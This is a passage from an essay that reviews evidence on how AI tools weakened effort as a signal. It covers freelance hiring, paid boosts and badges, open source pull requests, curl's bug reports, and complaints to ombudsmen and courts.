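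Effort was still linked to offers among workers who used the tool. Most of them sent the draft with little or no editing. When a worker spent one standard deviation longer revising, the chance of an offer was 0.29 percentage points higher, about two-thirds of the average offer rate for applications from the tool. Galdin and Silbert's results suggest that the extra time didn't make the letters more tailored. Employers may have noticed something else in the revised letters, or workers may have revised more carefully when the job suited them.

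There is also evidence that AI can help with writing without weakening the signal. In *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers Resumes Increases Hires*, Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton ran an experiment with nearly half a million jobseekers, some of whom got algorithmic help with their resumes. Employers hired those people 8% more often, and the researchers found no sign that the employers were less satisfied with them. They explain that clear writing makes ability easier for employers to see, rather than proving it.

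These results are compatible because the resume tool mainly corrected spelling and grammar, while the Freelancer.com tool made applicants appear to have thought about the job. Employers there had never paid extra for good English. By the same reasoning, an ombudsman loses little when a tenant uses AI to fix the grammar of a complaint, but could lose a great deal when AI adds plausible details that the tenant never checked.

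### Who gets hired when letters mean less

As cover letters became less informative, employers relied more on work histories. Cui and colleagues found that the link between a worker's reputation score and callbacks grew 22% stronger. Qian and Yu predict this kind of shift in their model of hiring, and Kuhle predicts one among readers of scientific papers.

A work history isn't a very good replacement. Galdin and Silbert estimate that everything an employer can observe about a worker apart from the proposal and the bid, including reputation, accounts for only about 3% of the variation in ability. Most applicants also have no history on the site. Before ChatGPT, 71% of applicants in the sample had never won a job there, and afterwards 84% had not.

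To estimate the harm, Galdin and Silbert simulated a market in which proposals carry no information. Employers in the simulation hired workers in the top fifth by ability 19% less often than in the market before ChatGPT, and workers in the bottom fifth 14% more often. These shifts are simulated, though Stafford presents them as something that happened on the site. Galdin and Silbert assumed, as Spence did, that able workers find effort easier, and they inferred each worker's ability from the bid and the time spent, because nobody tested the workers. They also removed the signal completely, whereas real employers still gave tailoring some weight.

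The observed totals barely changed. Employers filled jobs at 97% of the earlier rate, and workers completed them at 99% of it. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring or wages in the first five months after the tool's release. These figures don't measure whether the better workers were still getting the jobs, and in the simulation most of the damage comes from better workers losing out.

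Employers in the simulation gain slightly, by less than 1%. Workers who can't show that they are better have to compete on price, so wages fall by 5%, and the savings make up for the weaker hires. Able workers bear the loss. An open source project has no wage to cut, so nothing would compensate a maintainer for spending time on weaker contributors.

As Stafford notes, Galdin and Silbert suggest that employers could also identify good workers by offering short trial contracts for a small piece of the job.

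### Paying to move up the list

A payment might do what the cover letter used to do. Another large freelance site, unnamed in the study, tried two versions of such a payment in 2021, before ChatGPT, when cover letters were presumably still informative. The site already charged workers to apply. They bought a currency called coins at 15 cents each and spent some on every application, unless the employer had invited them.

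In the first experiment, workers could bid extra coins to "boost" an application into one of three places at the top of the employer's list. Filippas, Horton and colleagues (2025), in *Sponsored Advertising in Labor Markets*, randomly varied what 106,788 employers saw. Some saw the ordinary list, on which boosting had no effect, and some saw the boosted applications at the top without a label. Others saw them at the top labeled "Highly Interested", and could hover over the label to learn that the worker had paid.

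Employers who saw the ordinary list hired from about 3.0% of the applications that workers had tried to boost and 1.5% of the rest, although they didn't know which were which. This means workers were spending their coins on applications that were already strong. The gap narrowed but remained when the researchers compared applications by the same worker, so workers were also picking jobs that suited them or trying harder on the applications they boosted.

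Being at the top added to this advantage, raising a worker's chance of getting the job by 32.5%. The label showing the employer that the worker had paid raised it by another 8.3%, for a total of 40.8%. About 80% of this increase came from position.

Employers hired boosted applicants largely on merits they could see for themselves, but payment was still a fairly good guide to which applications were worth reading. A maintainer with more pull requests than time needs such a guide before opening any of them.

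Weak applicants had little reason to imitate strong ones by boosting. Boosting increased the chance of an interview by 29% but did not improve an applicant's chances after the interview, so a weak applicant could pay for the employer's attention and still be rejected. Workers also boosted selectively. Among those who sent at least five applications and boosted at least one, the typical worker boosted about 18% of their applications.

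The total number of hires didn't increase. When employers saw boosted applications labeled and listed first, they hired from about 1.3% of the unboosted ones, down from 1.5%, so roughly one in seven of those hires went to somebody else. In *Can Costly Signals Fix Hiring?*, a summary of the research for MIT, LaMontagne concludes that a small cost doesn't disadvantage strong candidates. That seems too generous, because the experiment didn't measure whether workers could afford to boost, and some of those who slipped down the list may have been strong candidates who couldn't spare the coins.

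It is also unclear whether employers made better hires. LaMontagne reports that employers who saw the label were more likely to hire the same worker again. The April 2025 version of the paper found no detectable difference between the groups of employers in how much they spent, how they rated their workers or any other outcome measured after the hire.

Boosting raised the chances of newcomers by at least as large a percentage as those of experienced workers, though from a lower starting point. Paying for a boost can therefore help people with no work history get started, if they can afford it.

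### A free flag and a 30-cent badge

The second experiment dealt with employers' invitations to apply for jobs, many of which went to workers who were too busy to take the work. For more than ten years, the site had let workers state their availability on their profiles for free. *Costly Capacity Signaling Increases Matching Efficiency* (Filippas, Horton and colleagues, 2025) compared how workers used this option when it was new and shortly before the experiment.

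| Availability on the profile | Share of workers when the flag was new | Share before the experiment | Invitations they accepted before the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 30 hours a week | 45% | 88.6% | 37.9% |
| Less than 30 hours a week | 33% | 4.2% | 25.2% |
| As needed | 22% | 7.3% | 37.8% |

The flag was useful at first, when workers who claimed more time turned down fewer invitations. By 2021 almost everyone claimed to be available full-time, and those workers accepted invitations no more often than workers who chose "as needed". The few who reported limited time still seemed to be telling the truth, judging by how often they declined.

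Workers had no reason to admit that they were busy, because an invitation is worth having even if they will probably decline it. Neglect also seems to have played a part. The share of workers who changed their flag in a given month dropped from about 4.5% to 0.6%, which made the flags less likely to match workers' current schedules.

In July 2021 the site began renting out an "Available Now" badge for two coins, or 30 cents, a week. The badge didn't move a worker up the search results. 243,126 workers in technical fields could rent one, but only about half of the 84,425 employers in the experiment could see it. Employers who could see the badge made 2.63% more contracts than those who couldn't. They also sent 9.7% more invitations to workers with badges and no fewer to workers without, so in this experiment the badge didn't take invitations away from other workers.

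Workers who rented the badge had more work than those who didn't, but they were also more willing to take on more. They accepted 55% of their invitations during the experiment, compared with 47% for everyone else. An algorithm that sent invitations to the people with the least work would have favored workers who were less likely to accept.

Thirty cents isn't much of a sacrifice, but it doesn't need to be. In Filippas and colleagues' model, the badge separates available workers from busy ones when its price satisfies

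gain to a busy worker ≤ price ≤ gain to an available worker.

A worker's gain from the badge is the number of extra invitations it brings times what each one is worth to that worker. They estimate that the badge brought about 0.04 extra invitations a day, or 0.28 a week, so a worker paid about $1.07 for each one. Suppose an invitation is worth $5 to a worker with free time and 50 cents to a worker without any. The badge is then worth $1.40 a week to the available worker and 14 cents to the busy one, so at 30 cents a week only the available worker rents it. At $2 neither would rent it, and at 10 cents both would, so the badge, like the free flag, would not show which of them was available.

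The badge's effect seems to have lasted better than the flag's. In August 2023, when workers in every field could rent the badge, they received over 50% more invitations on days when they had it than they averaged on days without it. This comparison isn't an experiment, and workers may rent the badge in the same week they improve their profiles, but it does extend past ChatGPT's release.

Free statements can also be informative under certain conditions, as Horton, Johari and Kircher show in *Cheap Talk Messages for Market Design*. In their experiment, employers could say how willing they were to pay for experience, and workers used these messages to decide where to apply and how much to ask for. Overstating the budget would presumably have attracted expensive applicants, so employers had a reason to be truthful that workers lacked when they claimed to be free all week.

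### From freelancers to volunteers and tenants

Freelancers keep the pay from jobs they win, so it makes more sense for them to spend coins on applications where they are a good match and more likely to be chosen. The amount they will pay therefore reflects how well they fit the job, which is what the employer wants to know. In open source, willingness to pay is a much weaker guide to a contribution's value. Someone who uses a program twice a year might find a security hole that affects a million other people. The report would be very valuable to the project, but the sender would gain little from it and might not pay even 30 cents to submit it. Somebody collecting merged pull requests for a job application might pay several dollars to get a trivial change to the top of the list.

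A tenant with no heating has a large private benefit to gain from complaining but may be short of money, so a payment sorts people partly by what they have in the bank. Even in hiring, the burden of applying can fall most heavily on the people an employer wants. Marginal Revolution's *Should you make it easier for people to apply?* (2021) quotes a field experiment in Ethiopia by Abebe, Caria and Ortiz-Ospina, in which an employer attracted more talented applicants by paying people a small sum to apply. They estimate that application costs were high, and higher for able jobseekers, whereas Spence assumed that signaling costs are lower for able people. Local recruiters underestimated how much the payment would help. A complaint office could likewise underestimate the harm done by a fee, since the people it deters never appear in its files.

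Freelancers also have more to fear from exposure than complainants or contributors do. A freelancer who buys an interview still has to get through it, and one who does poor work gets a poor rating on an account that took time to build. Before ChatGPT, about seven in eight applications in Galdin and Silbert's sample came from workers who had already won at least one job on the site. By contrast, a complainant may deal with an ombudsman only once in a lifetime, and an insincere contributor can abandon an account after a few rejections.

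The interview also takes up the employer's time, but employers accept this because they need to fill the job and can stop interviewing once they have. A maintainer who reads a paid submission and finds it worthless has still lost the half hour that the payment was supposed to protect.

The badge worked because a person has only so many hours in a week, so a busy worker gains little from another invitation. The owner of an AI agent can run more copies and is hardly ever too busy. A badge at a flat 30 cents a week would cost an owner who sends a thousand submissions that week 0.03 cents for each. A charge on each submission, like a boost, would deter more. If one pull request in fifty gets merged and a merged one is worth $20 to the owner, each submission is worth 40 cents on average, and any charge above that makes submitting unprofitable. But this works only if the owner's gain depends on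 acceptance. Someone who wants a busy-looking profile, or who is testing an agent on other people's projects, benefits from sending the request whatever happens to it, and a charge would have to exceed that benefit too.

Neither experiment tested whether payment reduces the number of applications. Workers couldn't tell which employers would see their boosts or badges, so they had no reason to send fewer applications to one group than to another. The experiments did show that payment can help recipients decide whom to look at first. A project that eventually reads everything could use this to read submissions in a better order. If a complaint office sold places at the top, however, it would be letting people jump the queue, and others would probably wait longer, since boosting produced no additional hires.

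A signal can also be scarce without costing money. LaMontagne mentions that Greenhouse, which makes software for handling job applications, has tried giving candidates a limited number of "dream job" flags. A candidate who flags one job has one fewer flag for the others, which is a sacrifice for somebody applying to two hundred jobs. A similar limit on complaints would require no sacrifice from a tenant who has only one landlord to complain about.

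## Records from open source projects

Unlike the freelance sites, open source projects don't record how long anyone worked on a submission. A researcher can see when a pull request arrived, who sent it and whether a maintainer merged it, but has to guess the effort from the submission's outcome.

### Acceptance rates in 294 projects

In *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source*, Afroz, Miller and colleagues collected the pull requests and issues (bug reports or requests for changes) opened in 294 well-known projects from January 2023 to December 2025, just over two million in all. They took the projects from a directory that points newcomers to suitable first tasks, and excluded accounts marked as bots.

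AI had reached all of open source at once, so the researchers had no unaffected projects to compare these with. They fitted a statistical model to the weekly figures for 2023 and 2024, projected those figures into 2025, and treated the gap between the projected and actual figures as the effect of AI.

| Gap from the projection for 2025 | Pull requests per week | Share merged |
|---|---|---|
| All contributors | 520 more (6.8%) | 1.1% lower |
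| Recurring contributors | 497 more (6.9%) | 3.5% lower |
| One-time contributors | 25 more (5.8%) | 18.2% lower |

One-time contributors are people who sent a project exactly one pull request or issue. Their merge rate ended up about nine percentage points below the projection, which implies that maintainers merged roughly 40% of these contributors' pull requests instead of the expected 50%.

Very few of the additional pull requests came from these people. They sent 25 extra a week across 294 projects, or one per project about every twelve weeks. Recurring contributors sent twenty times as many extra pull requests, and some of these contributors were probably paid staff. At Kibana, a data visualization tool developed by the company Elastic, the weekly average rose from 364 pull requests in 2024 to 545 in 2025. That increase of 181 equals about a third of the excess for the whole sample,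 although the project was already growing.

The 18% drop has at least three possible causes. Strangers' work may have become worse, maintainers may have become more suspicious of it, or maintainers may have been so busy with regular contributors that they gave strangers less time. In the third case, a fee or hassle aimed at strangers would hardly reduce maintainers' workload.

The merge rates in the table are also inconsistent, probably because Afroz and colleagues made a separate projection for each row. If recurring contributors' rate fell by 3.5% and one-time contributors' by 18.2%, and the mix of the two barely changed, the overall rate should have fallen by something in between, but it fell by only 1.1%. The mismatch is around two percentage points, enough to cast doubt on the first two rows but not on the nine-point fall for one-time contributors.

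The choice of January 2025 as the starting point is a bigger weakness. The researchers chose 2025 because complaints on blogs, on Reddit and on a mailing list for open source mentors clustered in that year. But the "before" years already contain AI-written work. Copilot, an AI coding assistant, launched in June 2022, and ChatGPT followed five months later. *Task Efficiency and Signaling in the Age of GenAI* (Ye, 2025) uses Copilot's launch as the start of AI help with code. Agents spread later and gradually. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites an estimate, based on more than 120,000 projects, that 22 to 29% had adopted them by February 2026. Both facts suggest that comparing 2025 with the two years before it understates AI's effect to date. The comparison could also overstate that effect, because it attributes to AI anything else that changed in 2025, such as GitHub's own growth.

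As a check, the researchers tested the model as if the change had come in January 2024. It correctly showed no effect on pull requests but did show one on issues, so something was already affecting issues before 2025. This makes it hard to draw any conclusion from their result that issue volume in 2025 was 8% below the projection.

The sample may also miss the projects in the most trouble, because the researchers excluded any that had turned off pull requests or issues. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) points out that once a project turns off pull requests, it disappears from every later sample of new pull requests.

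### Pull requests that maintainers called slop

Merge rates don't show why a maintainer rejected a pull request. For *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose looked for pull requests that maintainers had marked as AI slop. They searched 10,000 popular, mature GitHub projects for pull requests with a label such as "ai-spam" or a word like "slop" in the title, since annoyed maintainers often rename these requests. After discarding 173 false matches, they had 1,786 pull requests from 76 projects, up to the end of July 2026.

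The earliest is from July 2024, and for about a year no month had more than five. There were 13 in September 2025, 50 in October, 62 in January 2026 and 342 in May, followed by 327 in June and 335 in July.

Some of that growth must come from the spread of the word "slop". The data leaves out maintainers who close a terrible pull request without renaming or labeling it, and projects that delete such requests. The totals are therefore a minimum, and more than 1% of projects may have a problem even though only 76 in 10,000 appear in the data.

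Two projects supply about 42% of the cases. Transformers, Hugging Face's library for running AI models, had 454 cases, and click, a Python library for building command-line programs, had 291. Half of the 76 projects had fewer than five. Any percentage for the whole set therefore partly reflects how these two teams handle their queues.

Of the 1,786 pull requests labeled as slop, 97.9% were closed without being merged, half of those within about six and a half hours. Maintainers merged 11. Somebody who labels a pull request as slop has usually already decided to reject it, so these figures aren't independent evidence that the code was bad.

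The size of the changes is more informative. The median slop pull request touched two files, the same as in an older study of 166,884 pull requests from before AI coding tools. Maintainers merged about 85% of those older pull requests. Two-thirds of the slop pull requests also linked to an issue. Small, tidy changes with a stated purpose used to be a fairly good sign, but here they appear among pull requests that maintainers rejected the same day. The slop study can't show how many good pull requests looked like these.

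Raskin and colleagues also recorded the reasons that maintainers gave, sometimes several for one pull request. These were the most common:

| Reason | All 76 projects | Without transformers and click |
|---|---|---|
| None given | 439 | 100 |
| Broke the project's AI policy | 141 | 90 |
| Change made no sense | 122 | 99 |
| "Looks AI to me" | 117 | 79 |
| Added nothing of value | 92 | 73 |
| Broke other contribution guidelines | 88 | 87 |
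| Author's profile | 82 | 68 |
| Duplicated an open pull request | 76 | 48 |
| Too little evidence of testing | 67 | 64 |
| Did not fix the problem | 64 | 56 |

According to the paper's summary, most of the pull requests were closed or flagged without a reason, but the paper's own count is 439, about a quarter. More than three-quarters of those came from the two big projects. In the other projects, maintainers gave no reason in roughly one case in ten. The researchers suspect fatigue is the cause, though a team may also have a policy of not arguing with people it considers spammers.

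Bots gave "Looks AI to me" as the reason in another 54 cases, which is worrying because a sincere beginner can do little about it. The same is true of rejection based on the author's profile. A bot at the transformers project flags accounts that are new or that have copied an unusual number of projects in a day. Employers on Freelancer.com similarly gave more weight to reputation once cover letters became less informative, and newcomers are at a disadvantage in both places.

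Maintainers cited a failure to build in 42 cases. They complained far more often about things a person would know after spending some time with the project, for instance that someone had already sent the same fix, that the supposed fault could never occur in practice, or that the code was due for removal.

### curl's bug bounty

Daniel Stenberg, who founded curl almost thirty years ago and still leads it, has commented publicly on such submissions for longer than anyone else. For six years curl ran a bug bounty, paying strangers who found security flaws in its code, and took their reports through HackerOne, a site that handles such programs.

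A bounty makes it worthwhile to submit a report that takes a minute to generate, even if the chance of winning is small. It also encourages people to exaggerate, and Stenberg saw many reports labeled critical. In 2024, before the surge in reports, about 15 or 16% described a real vulnerability, so the team read six or seven for each one. By July 2025 the share was about 5%, or one in 20, and Afroz and colleagues cite a later account that puts it between one in 20 and one in 30. The number of reports had also more than doubled. If curl had received 100 reports in a year before the surge, about 15 would have been real. After it, curl would have received over 200, of which perhaps ten would have been real.

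Stenberg tried several remedies before giving up on payments. LWN, a news site about Linux and free software, describes a form that required reporters to declare whether they had used AI. Three or four reports had honest answers before people stopped admitting they had used AI. Bans failed because a banned user could open a new account the next day. Public shaming worked a little. According to Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] December 20, 2025*, twelve reports arrived through HackerOne in the week before Christmas, and the team confirmed none of them. The team also received some good reports that week, partly by email.

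The project announced the end of the bounty in January 2026 and stopped paying on February 1. On the same day, curl moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub, which makes the effects of the two changes hard to separate. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] February 12, 2026*, noted that slop had already turned up in the new inbox and that it was too early to judge. At the end of the month, Stenberg, in *curl security moves again*, described the inflow as much reduced, but wondered whether people hadn't found the new address yet. GitHub's reporting system lacked features the team needed, so on March 1 curl went back to HackerOne, still without paying.

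The reports then improved, and by April Stenberg (2026), in *High-Quality Chaos*, had declared the slop problem over. The share of reports that identified real vulnerabilities had returned to 15 or 16%, and many of the others identified ordinary bugs. Almost every reporter used AI. Reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and by late May at four to five times the 2024 rate, or more than one a day.

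Elektroniktidningen's *New problem* quotes Stenberg crediting the rise in good reports mainly to better tools. In an informal poll, maintainers of more than twenty other projects, including the Linux kernel, Firefox and Python, told him they saw the same trend, though curl's payments had nothing to do with their queues. Ending the bounty may well have helped in February, because people with only a chatbot and a hope of prize money no longer had a reason to write, but it can't explain why good reports then arrived in record numbers from people who expected no money.

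The better reports made the work harder. A false report takes up the team's time only until somebody shows that it is false. Stenberg explains in *ignore the slop* and other posts from the same months that with a real one, the team has to judge how serious the flaw is, write a patch, work out when the flaw first appeared, write a public advisory and correspond with the reporter. So a sincere sender with a correct finding takes up more of a maintainer's time than someone who sends a false report. In late May, with half the release cycle still to go, curl had a record twelve confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for its next release. Stenberg was working more hours than ever, and his wife had begun to worry about it.

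The team responded by accepting no vulnerability reports in July, as Stenberg (2026) announced in *curl summer of bliss*. One person emailed one anyway, and Stenberg ignored it. The maintainers went back to neglected code and reviewed waiting pull requests, and Stenberg (2026) writes in *What the bliss taught us* that they remembered why they liked the work.

They expected to receive a month's worth of reports on reopening day. The first arrived after half an hour, but Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] August 8, 2026*, counted only seven in the first week, one of them a real vulnerability. At the spring rate, July alone should have produced more than thirty. Apparently many people who might have reported something in July didn't hold on to it until August. The month's wait was an ordeal that discouraged people from reporting, but nobody knows what the missing reports contained. Some of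 the dip may have been due to chance or holidays, although other security teams that Stenberg belongs to saw no real drop in reports.

By October submissions had surged again, and Stenberg describes every key maintainer as overloaded in *Scrutinize our assessments* and the posts around it. Since October 26 curl has asked people to post minor vulnerabilities in public, where anybody can help assess and fix them. Over 90% of submissions in recent years were below "high" severity. Publishing minor vulnerabilities early gives attackers slightly longer to exploit them, and the team accepted that risk.

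Giving up on reports altogether would have been worse. On September 15, Luna Tong of Anthropic reported a flaw, found with the company's new scanner, that in rare conditions let a malicious server run its own code on a curl user's machine. It was one of the worst flaws found in curl in a long time. The report included everything the team needed to reproduce the problem, and they confirmed it within hours.

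### Patches that are nearly right

Pull requests also seem to be improving in some places. De Icaza (2026), in *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions*, estimates that AI played some part in about 80% of the pull requests to SwiftTerm, a seven-year-old library for displaying a command-line window inside an app. De Icaza used to look through other people's copies of the library to see what they were struggling with. The early AI-written changes there covered up symptoms, and one person had apparently run an agent on every open issue at once. None of these changes were worth merging. Over the past year, the fixes have gone from plainly wrong to roughly right, and many users who would once have sent only a bug report now send a patch as well.

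De Icaza assumes that each pull request comes from somebody who ran into a real problem. That is probably true of SwiftTerm, whose contributors tend to need a working terminal in their own app. The assumption did not hold at tldraw, where strangers' AI tools were fixing bugs that Ruiz's script had made up. De Icaza's account is also one maintainer's impression of one library, and most of the patches still need work.

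Some contributors can't do that work, and De Icaza calls them "Promptsplainers". When a maintainer points out a flaw, they paste the comment into a chatbot and paste the answer back, without looking at the code. Even an occasional one is infuriating. De Icaza copes partly by running AI reviewers on a patch before he reads it line by line, and he finishes an important fix himself if the contributor disappears. A maintainer with hundreds of open requests couldn't do this for all of them.

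As a contributor, de Icaza sent Godot, a large open source game engine, a small bug fix that his team was already using in its own product, and openly stated that AI had helped. Godot rejected it under its rules on AI. His team has 60 to 80 other improvements, and expects to keep such fixes in its private copy rather than fight over the rules.

A contributor who hears that story learns not to disclose AI use. In Raskin and colleagues' data, only 13.9% of contributors disclosed it up front, and another 1.6% did when a maintainer asked. The data cover only pull requests that appear to have been rejected, so the rate among all contributors could be quite different, but curl's declaration form failed in the same way. Lachmann's sparrows stay honest because others punish false claims, whereas a project punishes honest disclosure if it rejects people who admit to using AI and can't reliably detect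 those who don't admit it.

### Contributions as a résumé

People also contribute to open source to get hired. Abou El-Komboz and Goldbeck (2024), in *Career Concerns As Public Good*, measured this using the GitHub activity of about 22,900 developers. They compared developers who moved for a job with developers who moved for other reasons. Both groups had the disruption of moving, but only the first had just been looking for work, so a difference in how their activity changed should come from the job search.

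The job movers were about 16% more active while they were searching. The increase went mainly to projects that made their existing work more visible and to programming languages that employers value. These contributions were less directly useful to other people. The search also prompted some people to contribute for the first time, and Abou El-Komboz and Goldbeck consider the overall effect good for the public, which gets free software as a result.

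People who contribute to advance their careers can still be sincere, and projects hope for newcomers who want a job and stand behind a useful patch. But the career motive was never closely tied to what projects needed. The hours of work involved limited how often people could act on it, because someone who had to give up a weekend for each contribution couldn't make very many.

AI has reduced the work of contributing (c in the earlier worked example) without reducing the benefit (b). Contributors quoted by Afroz and colleagues describe people collecting merged pull requests for their résumés in a difficult job market, and one suspects others of building believable profiles to slip malicious code into software later. Someone with that plan would put up with a lot of inconvenience.

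The motive should weaken if employers stop being impressed, as clients on Freelancer.com did with tailored letters. Ye has some evidence that this has started, from open source projects run by US public companies. Ye compared developers whose programming languages AI handles well with other developers, before and after Copilot's launch. Among those with the most to gain from AI, senior developers coded more, while juniors didn't and turned to more original projects instead. Among juniors who changed employers, the more inventive ones tended to move up and those who had mostly written code moved down. Ye takes this to mean that plain code now earns less credit. These developers worked for companies and had been on GitHub for more than seven years on average, so the result may not hold for a student looking for a first job.

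Even an employer who ignores the code might care that a maintainer accepted it. Anyone can now produce a plausible patch, but merging it into a respected project still requires approval from someone who knows the software. If employers start to think this way, the valuable part of a contribution is the maintainer's judgment, which the maintainer usually provides for free, and applicants will have more reason to seek that approval.

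### Which kind of filter effort was

If effort was a signal, its loss should have made good and bad submissions harder to tell apart, regardless of how many arrived. Several of these records fit that reasonably well. In 2025 maintainers merged a much smaller share of strangers' contributions, although strangers sent only slightly more, and curl received plausible reports of flaws that didn't exist. The pull requests that maintainers flagged as slop, most of them from 2026, were typically as small as ordinary ones. This evidence isn't conclusive, because overworked maintainers would also merge less from strangers, and curl received twice as many reports as well as worse ones.

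curl's record for 2026 points more clearly to effort as a price. Compare 2024 with the spring of 2026. The share of reports that described a real vulnerability was the same or slightly higher, so a report told the team at least as much as it used to. The difference was that four or five times as many arrived. A team that had coped in 2024 was close to breaking two years later. The hours it once took to find and document a flaw had held back people with correct findings, and had protected the maintainers from more good reports than they could use. Some of the strain came from the reports themselves, which now run to hundreds of lines. But volume is the obvious suspect, and this is the nearest thing in these records to a comparison where quality stayed put and volume rose.

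The idea that effort was evidence of understanding fits patches best. It predicts a Promptsplainer with a nearly correct fix, and many of the reasons for rejecting slop come down to ignorance of the project. Understanding matters less for security reports, because a script that reliably triggers a flaw proves the flaw exists even if the sender couldn't have written the script. Stenberg does ask reporters to write the first paragraph themselves, on the grounds that anyone who can't explain the problem in a few sentences needs to do more work, but the team would still fix a real flaw if the report lacked that paragraph.

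On balance, the evidence as of late 2026 favors the explanation that AI has made reports easier to produce, though it comes mostly from one unusually well-documented project. A test of sincerity would therefore do little to restore the old filter, because most of the people now writing to curl have found something real, even if it is only a bug, and would pass. If curl took a deposit and returned it for every accurate report, it would refund most deposits and still have nearly as many reports to review.

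## Records from complaints and claims to public bodies

Curl's maintainers stopped accepting vulnerability reports for a month because the reports had worn them out. Courts and ombudsmen usually can't do the same, because the law obliges them to deal with whatever people send. Some also publish how often complaints turn out to be justified, which helps to show whether the effort complaining used to take kept out weak complaints or only people who found it hard to complain.

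### Eighty-four services under strain

Schmitz and colleagues searched 12 countries for public services that AI has put under strain. They call the problem *agentic flooding*, a surge in the number or complexity of requests, caused by AI agents, that strains a service. They count an ordinary chatbot that can search the web as an agent, and very few of their cases involve software acting alone. In 87% of the cases, AI helped produce legally sophisticated text, and people generally did the rest by hand.

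An AI model with web search first suggested 2,288 services that might be affected, in 13 areas of government such as benefits, courts and freedom of information. To be included, a service had to meet three conditions. AI had to have a specific, plausible way of making requests easier. Official statements or another good source had to show a matching change in the requests, and rising numbers alone didn't count. The body itself or a reputable outside source also had to attribute the change to AI. AI models did most of the searching, and a researcher checked each case before including it.

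Eighty-four services in 11 jurisdictions met all three conditions. Officials themselves blamed AI in 58 of them. Requests became more numerous in 50 cases (60%) and longer or more complex in 76 (90%). Both changes occurred in 42 cases, while in 34 requests took more work but did not become more numerous. Some letters to German social courts ran to more than 4,000 pages. Increases in the number of requests and in the time each one takes multiply, so if an office gets twice as many complaints and each takes 50% longer to handle, its workload triples.

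Schmitz and colleagues don't claim that AI caused any of these surges, because demand for a public service also changes with the law, the economy and the news. They have yearly figures for only 25 of the 84 cases, and some of those figures start rising before ChatGPT's release. They also collected only positive cases, which can't show what share of services has the problem. They excluded services mainly because no official or outside source had publicly blamed AI. Сизов (2026) writes in *Агенти штучного інтелекту завалюють державні служби своїми запитами*, a Ukrainian news article about the research, that requests in most of the 84 cases were roughly flat until 2022 and have risen ever faster since, but 25 sets of yearly figures are too few to support that claim.

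Schmitz and colleagues argue that if AI weren't increasing demand at any of these services, a great many officials and outside observers would have to be making the same mistake independently. But their judgments may not be independent. Officials in different countries read the same news about AI, and an agency that wants a bigger budget or permission to charge a fee has a reason to blame AI. Officials can also recognize a chatbot's prose much more easily in a long letter than in a short online form, which may partly explain why long letters are so common in the data.

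### Housing complaints, benefit claims and their other causes

The Housing Ombudsman (2026), a free service that settles disputes between social landlords in England and their residents, published these figures in its annual report for 2024-25:

| Year | All complaints and enquiries | Formal cases | Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020-21 | 15,914 | 2,253 | 2,185 |
| 2021-22 | 26,259 | 4,001 | 2,618 |
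| 2022-23 | 32,126 | 5,109 | 2,641 |
| 2023-24 | 40,945 | 8,176 | 5,465 |
| 2024-25 | 44,508 | 11,349 | 7,008 |

According to Сизов, complaints to the Ombudsman rose from 2,600 in 2022 to just over 7,000. Those numbers match the last column, which counts decisions. The number of decisions depends on staffing as well as on the number of complaints, and the Ombudsman enlarged its team by 20% in 2024-25.

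The number of formal cases is a better guide to demand. It grew by a factor of about 2.3 between 2020-21 and 2022-23, and by about 2.2 over the next two years. ChatGPT was available for only the last four months of the first period. The 2020-21 figure may be low because of the pandemic, but cases were growing fast before chatbots could have had much effect.

Specification Online's *Ombudsman reveals 323% rise in severe maladministration findings* (2023) lists other reasons for complaints: poor property conditions, changes in the law, media attention and the inquest into the death of Awaab Ishak, a two-year-old who died after living with mold in his family's flat. Parliament later passed Awaab's Law, which sets deadlines for social landlords to deal with dangerous damp and mold. The Ombudsman expects demand to stay high, partly because AI makes complaining easier and partly because landlords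 are still adjusting to their new duties.

AI may have done more to help people persist with complaints than to start them. In 2024-25 complaints and enquiries rose by 9%, but formal cases rose by 39%. The ratio of formal cases to contacts increased from 14% in 2020-21 to 25% in 2024-25. A resident who wants a formal ruling must first take the complaint through the landlord's own process, and a chatbot can write the next letter for a resident who might otherwise give up. However, the same pattern would appear if landlords had ignored residents' earlier letters.

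In Germany, the social courts hear disputes about benefits. *KI belastet Sozialgerichte und gefährdet Ansprüche* (2026), a press release from the judges' association Neue Richter*innenvereinigung, reports a 55% increase in urgent cases in one state, North Rhine-Westphalia, and attributes only part of it to AI. In an urgent case, the claimant asks for a provisional order before the court decides the main dispute. Schmitz and colleagues describe the 55% more broadly, as a rise in caseload in 2025 that some of these courts largely attribute to AI.

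Ordinary suits in the same state increased much less. Justiz NRW's *Geschäftsentwicklung der Klagen vor den Sozialgerichten* (2026), the state's official count, records 66,308 new suits in 2025. That is 9.3% more than in 2024, but far fewer than the 89,384 filed in 2018, when people did not have chatbots to help them. The backlog grew by about 3,500 suits, to 84,702. The courts finished about 3,300 fewer suits than in 2024, and if they had finished as many, the backlog would have grown by fewer than 300. Either longer filings or a shortage of judges could explain why they finished fewer.

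Berlin's social court registered 23,265 new suits and urgent applications in 2025, 3,216 more than in 2024, according to the Sozialgerichtsbarkeit Brandenburg (2026), the court system of the neighboring state. The Berlin court's intake had already been rising for some time. By far the largest group of cases in the region concerns basic income support for jobseekers, so stricter decisions on that benefit could raise the totals even without AI.

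The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which handles complaints about banks and lenders, saw a fivefold rise over roughly the same years as the Housing Ombudsman, according to Сизов. Individuals using chatbots may account for some of it. But Schmitz and colleagues point out that claims companies have long sent templated claims in bulk for a share of the proceeds, and they can multiply their output with or without AI. The Property Ombudsman, a British scheme for complaints about property businesses, received over 50% more complaints in the first half of 2026 than in the same months of 2024. *Property complaints surge 50% as AI reshapes disputes* (Loc, 2026) lists AI among the causes, along with growing awareness of consumer rights and the new Renters' Rights Act.

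### Weak complaints or weak complainants

If the effort of writing a complaint had mainly deterred people with weak cases, the share that the Housing Ombudsman upholds should have fallen as writing got easier. At first it rose. In 2022-23 the Ombudsman found against landlords on more than half of the points it ruled on for the first time. The share was 71% in 2024-25, down two points from the previous year, according to the Housing Ombudsman's *Annual Complaints Review 2024-25*. A broader measure, the share of investigated cases in which the landlord had failed in at least one respect, stayed at 85% in 2024-25, although formal cases had risen by 39%.

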